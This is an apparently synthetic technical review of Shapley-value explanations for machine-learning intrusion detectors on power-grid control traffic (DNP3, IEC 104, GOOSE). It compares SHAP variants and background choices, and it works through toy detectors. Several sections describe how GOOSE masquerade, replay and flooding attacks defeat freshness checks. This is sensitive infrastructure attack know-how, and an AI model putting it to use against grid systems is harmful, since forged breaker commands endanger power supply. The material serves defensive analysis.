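# Shapley-value explanations of intrusion alarms in power-grid control traffic: when they point to the cause and when they mislead

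## Grid control messages, intrusion detectors and what an alarm leaves unexplained

Electric utilities run their networks by exchanging short digital messages, such as a voltage reading sent from a substation to a control room, a command to open a circuit breaker (the heavy switch that connects a line or cuts it off), or a confirmation that the breaker opened. An intrusion detection system monitors this traffic and raises an alarm when a message or a pattern of messages resembles an attack. Many of the newer systems use machine learning and output only a score. To help explain the score, a Shapley-value explanation is often added, which divides it among the detector's inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. The operator, meaning the control-room or security worker who has to act on the alarm, then gets a ranked list of input features along with it. Starting the investigation at the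 top of that list makes sense if the feature with the most credit is also where the trouble began, and judging that requires some knowledge of the messages.

### What the messages do

The protocols DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104 connect a control centre with distant equipment. A third protocol, GOOSE, connects devices inside a substation, where messages must arrive within a few milliseconds.

DNP3 (Distributed Network Protocol 3) is the usual choice in North America. The DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) calls the control-centre computer the master and the field computers outstations. The master polls each outstation for its current values: two-state data such as whether a breaker is open or closed, analog readings such as current and voltage, and running counts such as kilowatt-hours. It usually requests only events, which are changes of state or readings that have moved by more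 than a set margin. Some outstations can also report a change without being polled. The master also sends commands, for instance to trip a breaker, either directly or in two steps that first select a control point and then operate it. Solar inverters and batteries use the same protocol to exchange measurements and commands. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026) work on this setting in *CyTReX*.

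IEC 60870-5-104, or IEC 104, does much the same job in Europe. Matoušek (2017), in *Description and analysis of IEC 104 Protocol*, describes how it carries the telecontrol messages of an older standard over ordinary internet transport. Each message has a type identifier for its content, a cause of transmission that records why the device sent it, and an address for the data point concerned. Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, simulated three regional grids. In these grids, field units send voltages and currents every ten seconds, with a cause code that means "periodic". They send a breaker's position when the control centre requests it, and also when the position changes, with a code that means "spontaneous". A field unit checks each command it receives, then either carries it out and returns an acknowledgement or, if it cannot comply, returns a refusal.

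GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) belongs to IEC 61850, the international standard for substation automation. A protective relay, the device that measures a line and decides when to disconnect it, publishes a GOOSE message on the substation's Ethernet, and every device that subscribes to that stream receives it. No subscriber confirms receipt. As *Validation of Embedded State Estimator Modules for Decentralized Monitoring* explains, the protocol makes up for this by repeating each message several times in quick succession. Three fields keep the repeats in order:

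- The state number, stNum, goes up by one whenever the reported content changes.
- The sequence number, sqNum, starts at zero with each new state and goes up by one with each repeat.
- The permitted lifetime, timeAllowedToLive, is the longest a subscriber should wait, in milliseconds, before it treats the message as lost. *FDIFormer* (2026) adds that running past it may trigger a fail-safe action.

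In quiet periods the publisher repeats the same state at a slow, fixed interval. When something happens it sends the new state at once and then repeats it at a very short interval, which doubles each time until it is back at the slow one. If T₀ is the first gap and T_max the slow interval, the gaps follow

T_i = min(2^i · T₀, T_max), for i = 0, 1, 2, …

If the first gap is 4 ms and the slow interval is 1,000 ms (illustrative figures), the gaps double from 4 ms to 512 ms, and the stream returns to its ordinary interval after about a second. A genuine event therefore produces a distinctive pattern in which stNum increases, sqNum resets to zero, and a burst of packets arrives and thins out. Subscribers use the same counters to check freshness, and they discard a message as stale if its stNum is lower than that of the last message they accepted.

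### Why nothing in the message proves who sent it

The basic GOOSE message has no encryption or authentication, so any device on the substation network can forge one from another device. The usual reason given is speed. The standard allows 3 or 4 ms for a trip command, depending on the performance class, and *Vulnerability and Impact Analysis of the IEC 61850 GOOSE Protocol* (Reda, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that several vendors left encryption out because their devices lacked the computing power to apply it in time. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the designers also assumed isolated, physically secured networks, but substations have since moved onto larger Ethernet networks. DNP3 has a similar history. A secure version exists but has seen limited deployment, which *Network and Device Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments* (2026)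 attributes to old devices, the burden of managing certificates and tight timing.

The speed argument against authentication has weakened. A companion standard, IEC 62351, lets the sender attach a message authentication code, a tag that it computes from the content and a key it shares with the receiver. In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the checking time at 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at worst, though on a modest general-purpose computer, not a relay. The tag also does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later, because the copy carries the same valid tag.

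### Attacks, and ordinary events that resemble them

The most direct attack is to forge a message containing a false status or an unauthorised command. Wrong counters can give a careless forgery away, but a careful attacker reads the current stNum and sqNum off the network and continues them correctly, which is why the literature calls this version a masquerade. A replay attack resends a genuine message that is out of date. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) demonstrates this with GOOSE packets recorded during a fault and sent again during normal operation. Suppression keeps genuine messages from reaching their subscribers, for example by reconfiguring a network switch. Flooding buries genuine traffic under injected packets. Herath and colleagues injected 1,000 packets per second, whereas a well-designed network normally carries well under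 100 GOOSE packets per second.

Some of these attacks are more dangerous than others. Herath and colleagues describe replay as a way to cause a false trip. But *GOOSEIDRS* (Alberto, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments with real protection devices in which replay, flooding and messages with inflated state numbers caused no visible misoperation, while masquerading caused it reliably. The freshness rule probably explains much of why replay failed, since an old message usually carries an old stNum.

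An attacker can falsify both commands and measurements on the links to the control centre. In one scenario from Wagner and colleagues, a compromised field unit connects to its neighbour and sends commands to open two breakers every three seconds until a substation loses power. In another, an attacker between a field unit and the control centre gradually raises a reported voltage over ten minutes while the real voltage stays the same. In a third, an attacker sends commands that gradually cut a generator's output and hides the effect with forged readings that continue the old trend.

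The breaker scenario has a real precedent. In April 2022, an adversary tried to black out part of Ukraine with malware named Industroyer2, and the targets included eight high-voltage substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment. The malware communicated using IEC 104. Its configuration contained the addresses of individual devices and data points (WeLiveSecurity, 2022).

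Harmless events can leave very similar traces. A real short circuit makes a relay publish a new state, with the same step in stNum, reset of sqNum and burst of repeats as a good masquerade. A fault that cascades through a substation makes many devices publish at once, and Moore notes that this "GOOSE storm" can reach the packet rates of a flood. Congestion can drop packets much as a suppression attack does. Maintenance can also leave such traces, because crews switch lines off and reroute power.

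Wagner and colleagues removed from their data the measurements that switching and maintenance affected most, which no operator could do on a working grid. One of the detectors they tested still raised 33 false alarms, all caused by benign events. Another raised 94 false alarms, 30 of them caused by benign events.

### What goes into a detector

Sen, Aust and colleagues (2024), in *On Process Awareness in Detecting Multi-stage Cyberattacks in Smart Grids*, sort a detector's possible inputs by the layer they come from. Network-flow statistics describe throughput, message frequency, round-trip time and the addresses at either end. Protocol fields come from inside the message, and for IEC 104 they include the type identifier, the cause of transmission and the object address. Physical process values are the readings, commands and statuses that the message delivers.

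The choice of inputs limits what an explanation can attribute an alarm to. A detector that receives only packet counts and timings may correctly flag an unauthorised breaker command because the connection was unusual. Its explanation can then attribute the alarm to the packet rate or the connection's duration, but never to the breaker command, which was not among the inputs. This matters in practice because public data for DNP3 and IEC 104 rely heavily on flow statistics. One example is the DNP3 dataset that *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Deep Learning Model for Intrusion Detection in Smart Grid* (2025) uses.

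Detectors for GOOSE more often use protocol fields, but seldom the raw fields alone. The dataset that Moore uses has 69 features, including electrical measurements, message fields and derived quantities (the change in stNum since the previous message, the change in sqNum, and the time since the last change of state). Alberto and colleagues compute 50 inputs from a few fields and arrival times. Derived features help detection a good deal, but they correspond less directly to individual fields. One forged stNum changes several features at once: the counter itself, its difference from the previous value and every rolling average that includes it.

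### How a detector decides

A classifier learns from examples labelled "normal" or "attack", then estimates the probability that each new message is an attack. Alberto and colleagues apply two thresholds to this probability, a lower one for a warning and a higher one for an attack. Zaboli and Hong (2025), in *Generative AI for Critical Infrastructure in Smart Grids*, point out that realistic, balanced training data are scarce for substations and that a new kind of attack requires retraining.

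A model of normal behaviour needs no attack examples. Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, train autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a record's features into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild the original from them. Having learned only from the normal traffic of a working high-voltage substation, the network rebuilds normal records well and strange ones badly. The gap is the reconstruction error. For a record with n features, where x_j is the observed value of feature j and x̂_j the rebuilt one,

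e = (1/n) · Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

The alarm sounds when e exceeds a threshold set from the largest errors on normal data. Two such models run side by side, one for the counters and one for timing and volume, and either can raise the alarm.

This kind of detector provides its own explanation of an alarm, since each feature's squared gap, (x_j − x̂_j)², is its contribution to the total error. Suppose the gaps for four features are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 4.00, so the last feature accounts for more than 98 percent of the error. The attacker may still have changed a different feature, because the network computes every x̂_j from the whole record, and a false value in one feature can spoil the reconstruction of another. The error also depends on what the training data included. The training captures of Lozano-Paredes and colleagues contain no switching or protection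 events, so a model trained on them could reconstruct a first genuine fault as poorly as an attack.

The oldest kind of detector is the hand-written rule. An engineer writes down what the protocol permits, for example that sqNum must rise by one with each repeat, and the software flags any violation. For DNP3, *Distributed Intrusion Detection System using Semantic-based Rules for SCADA in Smart Grid* (2024) derives rules from normal traffic patterns and gives special treatment to time-sensitive commands such as select and operate. A rule-based alarm needs no Shapley value, because the broken rule is the explanation. However, rules miss attacks that don't break them. When Herath and colleagues tested a rule check on GOOSE, it caught the replayed message but missed the masquerade, because the forged packet had correct counters and correct timing for a new event. Under flooding, it lost track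 of the counters and began to discard genuine messages. Adding the authentication code fixed both problems, although it could not recover packets deliberately dropped in transit and only raised an alarm about the loss.

### A forged message and three questions about it

Alberto and colleagues carried out the masquerade in a laboratory on relays from several manufacturers. A device is publishing the state "breaker closed" with stNum 1 and has reached sqNum 55. An attacker who can read and write on the network sends a message in that device's name with stNum 2, sqNum 0 and the command to open. The subscribers accept the message because its state number is higher and there is no tag to check, and the breaker opens. The real publisher has registered no event, so it continues with stNum 1 and sqNum 56, which the subscribers now discard as stale. The attacker keeps repeating the forgery and later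 sends stNum 3 with a command to close. If the real publisher then has a change to report, it will number it 2, which is again too low. The real publisher cannot control the breaker until some message restores a valid state with a higher number.

Suppose a classifier catches this and the operator wants to know why. That "why" can mean at least three things.

Asking why an alarm fired can mean asking which inputs moved the detector's score. The answer might be the drop in sqNum from 55 to 0, or an indicator that the state changed without a matching command. Such an answer describes the detector. It can be completely correct without bringing anyone closer to finding the attacker, since a genuine trip also resets sqNum.

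Or the operator may be asking which field or device somebody manipulated. The attacker set three fields in the forged message. The command opened the breaker, while the two counters only got the command accepted, so an explanation that credits sqNum points to a manipulated field but not to the one that opened the breaker. The manipulated device is harder to identify, because the message carries the name of a relay that nobody touched. If the detector keeps one running record per publisher name, that record will show stNum falling from 2 back to 1 when the real publisher's next message arrives. Many detectors treat such a backward step as a violation, so the alarm and all its feature credit may then land on a genuine message.

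Finally, the operator may want the root cause, the event without which none of this would have happened. Alberto and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get onto the network through a compromised engineering workstation. That compromise may be weeks old, and no counter or arrival time in the GOOSE stream records it.

The answers can also differ completely. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the attackers who caused a power outage in Ukraine in late 2022 probably tripped the breakers using the victim's own control tools. A command sent from the legitimate control system can be well formed in every field and arrive unaltered, so an intrusion like this may involve no forged field at all. When the root cause is a real short circuit, or a relay that an engineer has set wrongly, there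 is no attacker.

Popoola and colleagues make a related complaint that when an alarm carries a single attack label, the analyst cannot tell whether it reflects a confirmed threat, a benign operating condition or something that needs more work. Wagner and colleagues observe that the substations someone may have to inspect are spread over a large area, so misreading an alarm can waste a crew's time on a trip to the relay named in the forged message, which will be in good order.

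## How the Shapley value divides an alarm among its features

The arithmetic behind a ranked list of features was developed to divide money that several players earn together, when what each player adds depends on who else takes part. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method adds the players one at a time, records how much the total rises as each one joins, and averages each player's rise over every possible joining order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP, which now covers a family of methods and a widely used software package. In SHAP, the input features are the players, the model's score is the money, and a feature's share is its credit.

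For a detector with n features, the credit of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features. S is any group of features that excludes i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in it. The value function v(S) is the detector's score when only the features in S are available, so the second bracket is the rise in score when i is added to S. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 · 2 · 1 = 6). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the first bracket as the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order.

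### One alarm in six orders

A toy detector checks GOOSE traffic for a jump in the state number, a burst of repeated messages and an unfamiliar sender. A jump and a burst each add 0.2 to the score. An unfamiliar sender adds nothing by itself, but a jump from one adds a further 0.6. An alarm with all three features scores 1.0, and the baseline, a record with none of them, scores 0.

| Order of arrival | Jump adds | Burst adds | Sender adds |
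|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, burst, sender | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Jump, sender, burst | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Burst, jump, sender | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Burst, sender, jump | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sender, jump, burst | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sender, burst, jump | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (the credit) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The jump has the largest Shapley value, 0.5. This is an average over the orders in which the features can be added: the jump contributes 0.2 when it is added before the sender and 0.8 when it is added after.

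Suppose the alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.7. Without the jump the score would have been 0.2, and without the unfamiliar sender 0.4, so both were necessary for the alarm. Without the burst it would have been 0.8, and the alarm would still have sounded. The jump's Shapley value is 0.5 and the sender's is 0.3, although the two were equally necessary. Someone looking for a root cause wants to know which features the alarm could not have happened without, and ranking features by Shapley value doesn't show this.

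### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, which the literature calls axioms.

Efficiency means that the credits add up to the difference between the alarm's score and the baseline's, here 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the operator can account for the whole score. But the credits also add up when the cause is not among the detector's inputs, such as a forged breaker command when the detector receives only flow statistics.

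Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every combination get the same credit. The extra 0.6 appears only when the jump and the unfamiliar sender are both present, so each gets 0.3. The split is even although the sender caused the jump in this example.

A null player is a feature that never changes the value, and its credit is zero. If the detector ignores message length, length should get nothing. (Some value functions break this link between the detector and the credit, because they let a correlated feature stand in for one that the detector uses.)

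Additivity means that if a score is the sum of several parts, each feature's credit for the whole score is the sum of its credits for the parts. The credits in the example can therefore be worked out one part at a time. The jump gets its own 0.2 plus half of the shared 0.6, the burst gets its own 0.2, and the sender gets the other half of the 0.6. Many real detectors add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, so their credits can be computed for each tree and then added.

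Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements. The main one they add is consistency, which means that a feature's credit must not fall if engineers change the detector so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

All of these guarantees apply only once v has been chosen. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

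### The same alarm against different background data

Most detectors cannot score a record with blanks in it, so the software has to fill the blanks with something. It usually takes the missing values from background data, a set of reference records. In the standard version it keeps the alarm's values for the features in S, copies the rest from a background record, runs the detector on the hybrid and averages over all K background records:

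v(S) = (1/K) · Σ_k f(x_S, b_k,rest)

Here f is the detector, x_S holds the alarm's values for the features in S, and b_k,rest holds the k-th background record's values for the remaining features. This is the marginal value function. A conditional value function draws their values from records that match the known ones, and a causal one models how the remaining features would respond to an intervention.

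The division in the toy example depends on the background. The unfamiliar sender might already be in the reference record, perhaps because the utility has just installed a new relay and collected its reference data that week. The jump then adds 0.8 wherever it comes in the order, the burst adds 0.2, and the sender adds nothing because it was there from the start. The background could instead be a genuine breaker operation, which has the jump and the burst but comes from a familiar sender and scores 0.4. The remaining 0.6 then all goes to the sender.

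| Background record | Its score | Jump | Burst | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar sender already present | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Genuine breaker operation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The detector and the alarm are the same in every row, so only the choice of background changes the credits. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a smaller model, the product of two inputs, and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its own baseline. An operator who suspects a masquerade wants to know how the message differs from a real trip, which the last row shows. But GOOSE publishers spend most of their time repeating an unchanged state, so a random sample of their traffic will give an answer much closer to the first row. Each credit is an average over the background records, so if half the records had no suspicious feature and half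 had only the unfamiliar sender, the jump would get 0.65 and the sender 0.15.

Practitioners commonly give little thought to the choice of background records. The official SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background records for tree models. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which explains a detector of network intrusions, uses 100 from the training data. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only benign records, so that each explanation compares the alarm with normal traffic. With KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method for computing the credits, it also repairs each hybrid record before the detector scores it, because copying some fields from another message can break the relations between fields. With the SHAP versions for trees and neural networks, it controls only the choice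 of background records.

The choice of background can greatly change how highly an explanation ranks the feature that caused an anomaly. In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) altered one random feature in normal records and checked how high each explanation ranked it. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so 1.0 means the altered feature always came first. On connection records from an ordinary computer network, with a detector based on reconstruction error, KernelSHAP scored 0.30 when the background was eight cluster centres from the training data and 0.85 when it was the eight training records nearest to the anomaly. On a medical dataset with a different detector, the result was reversed, with 0.78 for the cluster centres and 0.09 for the nearest records. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*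 (2025) also selects its background by similarity, but the reversal means that neither method is a safe default for a substation, and that a list of credits means little without a description of the background used.

### How software computes the credits

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every combination of features, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Three features have 8 combinations, and 20 have about a million. With 20 features and 100 background records, explaining one alarm takes about 105 million runs of the detector. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. The GOOSE detector of Alberto and colleagues has 50 inputs, which give about 1.1 quadrillion combinations.

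One way out is to sample the orders at random. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes a different route and turns the problem into a regression. It fits a simple sum to the detector's scores,

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i · z_i

where z_i is 1 if feature i keeps the alarm's value and 0 if the background supplies it, and φ_0 is the baseline score. Each combination counts in the fit with the weight

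w(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of features that keep the alarm's value and C(n, |z|) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, a combination that keeps just one of them has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. For the empty and the full combination the weight is infinite, which means that the sum must match those two scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all combinations included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

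The regression can fit the intermediate scores poorly and still return the correct credits. In the toy example, it returns exactly 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but it misses four of the six intermediate scores by 0.3, because one number per feature cannot represent an effect that occurs only when features are combined. For instance, the jump alone scores 0.2, but the fitted sum gives 0.5.

KernelSHAP needs only the detector's outputs, so it works with any model. In practice it tries only a sample of the combinations, by default 2,048 plus twice the number of inputs. This sampling adds noise to the credits, so two features with similar credit can swap ranks between runs.

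TreeSHAP avoids the noise, but it works only for detectors built from decision trees. As *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes, it moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of all combinations would end in each leaf, instead of trying the combinations one at a time. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results over the trees. The number of steps grows with T · L · D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For a detector with 1,000 trees, 32 leaves per tree and depth 5, that is on the order of 800,000 steps, regardless of the number of features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the number of steps further.

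*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compares TreeSHAP with an older shortcut that followed only the order in which the tree tests its features, which amounts to reading one row of the six-order table. When an alarm requires several conditions at once, the shortcut gives much less credit to conditions near the top of the tree than to those near the bottom, whereas TreeSHAP treats them equally. The paper also offers interaction values, which report pairs of features separately and would show the 0.6 in the toy example as a joint effect.

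TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, but it still needs a value function, and the software offers two. One uses a background dataset as described above. The other needs no background dataset and instead uses the number of training records that went down each branch. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different credits whenever features are correlated. GOOSE features are heavily correlated because many of them derive from the same few fields. If a study mentions only "TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which value function it used.

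### One alarm or an average over many

The explanations so far each cover a single alarm, but many papers instead show a plot that combines the explanations of many records. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, for example, draws its summary plot from 100 test records and reports that the leading features fit typical flooding attacks. Other papers rank features by the average size of their credit, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

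An average describes how the detector behaves over a particular test set, but it can be badly wrong about an individual alarm. If 95 of 100 alarms are floods with a credit of 0.9 for packet rate, and the other 5 are masquerades with a credit of 0.6 for the sender, packet rate averages 0.855 and the sender 0.03. An operator who consults these averages during a masquerade will start with packet rate, which had nothing to do with the alarm. A plot that shows each record as a separate dot is better, and Lundberg and colleagues used such plots to find rare but strong risk factors for death. Even so, the plot would show that some alarms depended on the sender, but not whether this one did.

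### Which number to explain when the detector measures surprise

A classifier has an obvious score to divide among the features. An autoencoder reconstructs every feature and produces a separate reconstruction error for each, so someone has to choose which number the Shapley values should add up to.

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain the features with the largest gaps between observed and rebuilt values one at a time, instead of dividing the total error. They pick enough of these features to cover a chosen share of the total, then use KernelSHAP to find which other inputs moved each feature's rebuilt value. Inputs that pushed it away from the observed value "contribute" to the anomaly, and those that pulled it closer "offset" it.

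Suppose an attacker resets sqNum to 0 although the breaker's state has not changed for a long time. The network has learned that sqNum rises with the time since the last change, so it reconstructs the value as 40. The top contributor is then the time since the last change, which the attacker did not alter. The forged sqNum is the value being explained, so it gets no credit for the gap between 0 and 40. The list is a reasonable explanation of why the network produced 40, but an operator who reads it as a list of suspect fields will start with one that was not forged.

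Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) made a similar choice in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a study of industrial control systems. They applied SHAP to the single feature with the largest prediction error, because the standard software expects a model with one output. The gradient-based methods in the same comparison explained the total error. When SHAP and those methods disagree in the study, it may be partly because they explain different quantities.

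The total error is also a single number, and Takeishi and Kawahara divide it directly. Their v(S) uses no background data. It holds the features in S at the alarm's values and adjusts all the others, within the neighbourhood of the alarm, to make the anomaly score as low as possible. If allowing sqNum to change makes the score drop sharply, sqNum gets most of the credit. On the computer-network records this method scored 0.87, compared with 0.30 for KernelSHAP with cluster centres, but ranking the features by their raw gaps, with no Shapley calculation, scored 0.86. With another detector on the same records, the raw-gap ranking scored 0.87 and their method 0.56. Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that their test favoured the simple ranking, because they altered features without regard to the rest of the record. They also say that locating an anomaly rigorously requires a physical or causal model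 of the system. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) shows in simulation that, with two dependent sensors, the credit can implicate the intact one almost every time once the anomaly is large enough.

### Windows of time

Many detectors read a window of recent records. A window of ten time steps with 69 features each has 690 inputs, and a credit for a single input, such as "feature 31, four seconds ago", is of little use. The usual remedy is to flatten the window into one long row, compute all 690 credits and add up the credits for each device.

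*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) forms the groups before the calculation and treats each group as one player, so all the inputs in a group become available or unavailable together. The groups can be moments in time, individual devices or whole stages of the industrial process. Grouping first changes the credits as well as the amount of computation. Adding up the credits afterwards favours whichever device has more columns in the data. If the extra 0.6 in the toy example needed all three features at once, each would get 0.2 of it, so the jump and the burst would get 0.4 together. If those two were a single player, they would get 0.3 and the sender would get the other 0.3.

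ShaTS was tested on SWaT, a small but working water treatment plant with six process stages, using a neural network trained on labelled attacks. The background was 500 windows, 12.1 percent of them anomalous. Of the 21 attacks the network detected, ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14, against 6 for KernelSHAP with credits added up afterwards, and an attacked process stage first in 19, against 8. (Counting only exact matches in the paper's attack-by-attack listing gives 13 and 5 for devices, the same gap.) In one attack, the targeted sensor received 91.7 percent of the credit from ShaTS and 17.8 percent from KernelSHAP. For the nine attacks whose start or end fell within the test data, grouping by moment also showed the anomaly entering or leaving the window.

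Grouping may not explain all of ShaTS's advantage over KernelSHAP. ShaTS sampled 880 combinations for each of its 44 device attributions, whereas KernelSHAP used 3,428 in total for 690 attributions, or about five for each. Some of the difference is probably noise from KernelSHAP's having too few samples.

Grouping features by device rather than by process stage can also change whether the explanation points to the right place. In one attack on a pump, ShaTS narrowly ranked the right pump first among the devices but ranked the wrong process stage first. In an attack on a valve, it ranked the right stage first but the wrong valve. In the first attack of the series, on an inlet valve, it gave the most credit to the level sensor of the tank behind the valve, which registers what the valve does.

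ShaTS was also faster. The plant records its state once a second, so each explanation has to take less than a second to keep up. ShaTS met this limit in most settings, and its running time stayed nearly constant as the window grew from 2 steps to 60, because the number of devices stayed at 44. On the grid, a GOOSE trip is over within milliseconds, so such an explanation could help investigators but would come too late to stop the trip. The training would be harder to reproduce on the grid, since few utilities have labelled attacks.

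A grid version would also need its own groups, and the obvious choice is to group by the publisher named in each message. In a masquerade, the impersonated relay's group would then get all the credit for the forged counters, the burst and the command.

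## Theory: what Shapley credit says about causes

The choice of groups determines what an alarm's score is divided among. The software must still substitute values for the features it treats as unknown, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which values to use. This matters to anyone looking for a root cause because, depending on the programmer's choice, the credit for the same alarm can go entirely to one feature, entirely to another, or half to each.

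Two very simple detectors show how this happens. Suppose that software cuts GOOSE traffic into short windows and records two yes-or-no features for each. J is 1 if the state number jumped, and R is 1 if a burst of repeats followed. The jump causes the burst, since the protocol makes a publisher repeat a new state quickly. In normal traffic the two always occur together, in 10 percent of windows, and the other windows have neither. The "burst detector" outputs the value of R and ignores J. The "jump detector" outputs J and ignores R. (Neither would be much use in a substation, because both would flag every genuine event, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

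Both detectors score 1 on an alarm window that has the jump and the burst, and 0.1 on average over normal windows, so the two credits must add up to 0.9. With two features there are only two orders of arrival, and the Shapley formula shrinks to

φ_J = ½ · [v(J) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(J,R) − v(R)]

with the letters exchanged for R. Here v(∅) is always 0.1 and v(J,R) is always 1. The dispute is about v(J) and v(R), the scores that the detector supposedly gives when only one of the two features is known.

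### Marginal values and the numbers fed to the detector

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. These are hard to compute, so their software treated the features as independent and in effect computed marginal values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values are the right ones and that SHAP should have been defined with them.

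Their argument separates a real feature from the number that somebody feeds into the model. The two are normally equal: the state number jumps on the network, and the software passes J = 1 to the detector. But an engineer with a copy of the detector can type in J = 0 instead, and nothing on the network changes. The inputs cause the score in a plain sense, because the program computes one from the other. To find the effect of an input on the score, the engineer needs no theory of how counters and bursts affect each other in a substation. Typing in some inputs also leaves the others as they were, so the others keep their ordinary joint distribution:

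E[score | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why so many papers call marginal values "interventional". The intervention happens in the software, however, and never on the grid.

For the burst detector, when only J is known, the software fills in R from the background, where R = 1 in 10 percent of windows, so v(J) = 0.1. When only R is known, it fully determines the detector's output, so v(R) = 1. The jump's credit is then ½ · (0.1 − 0.1) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0, and the burst gets the whole 0.9. For the jump detector the credits are reversed, with 0.9 for the jump and 0 for the burst, so in both cases the credit goes to the feature that the detector reads.

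Janzing and colleagues use almost the same example to argue against conditional values. Their two features are always equal, and each takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. The model ignores one of them, but the conditional version still gives that feature a credit of 0.25 when its value is 1 and −0.25 when its value is 0. This is consistent with Shapley's null-player axiom, because the ignored feature changes the conditional v, but it violates most users' assumption that a feature gets credit only if the model uses it.

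They also ran a numerical comparison, which is weaker evidence than the argument. For linear models, they defined a feature's correct credit as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. On simulated data and smartphone motion data, marginal Shapley values came much closer to this than conditional values did. But for a linear model, credit defined this way is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison shows how far conditional values depart from marginal ones, not which to prefer.

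### Conditional values and windows that can occur

To compute a marginal value for J, the software combines the jump from the alarm with the absence of a burst from a quiet window, a pairing the protocol never produces. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) describes the same problem in census data, where the calculation can give a person who has never married the relationship "husband".

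This objection has real force in the two-detector example. The burst detector and the jump detector agree on every window that normal traffic contains, since J and R are always equal there. They differ only on a jump without a burst or a burst without a jump. So the whole difference between their marginal credits comes from how they score windows that normal traffic never contains. (How much such rule-breaking queries distort explanations of real detectors is a matter for experiment.)

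Conditional values avoid such windows, because every background window that matches a known jump also has a burst. For the burst detector, v(J) is therefore 1, and v(R) is also 1, so each feature gets ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0 = 0.45. The jump detector gives the same result, so one cannot tell from the conditional credits which detector the utility has installed.

Whether this is a defect depends on how one views indirect influence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask whether a feature that the model ignores should get credit when it is a good proxy for one that the model uses. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination may well want the proxy to get credit, but an engineer repairing a detector probably won't, because changing the ignored feature doesn't change the model's output.

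Kumar and colleagues argue that both choices have serious faults. Conditional values require an estimate of how every possible set of features depends on every other, which is extra modelling unrelated to the detector. The credits also depend on which features are listed, including ones the detector ignores. Suppose an engineer adds a third feature to the example, a flag for sqNum returning to zero, which always accompanies the jump. The detector ignores it. Under conditional values, each of the three features now gets 0.3 of the 0.9, whereas the original two got 0.45 each. If the detector also responds to an independent feature with a credit of 0.4, that feature moves from third place to first, although neither the detector nor the alarm has changed. GOOSE detectors are prone to this problem because they have many derived features.

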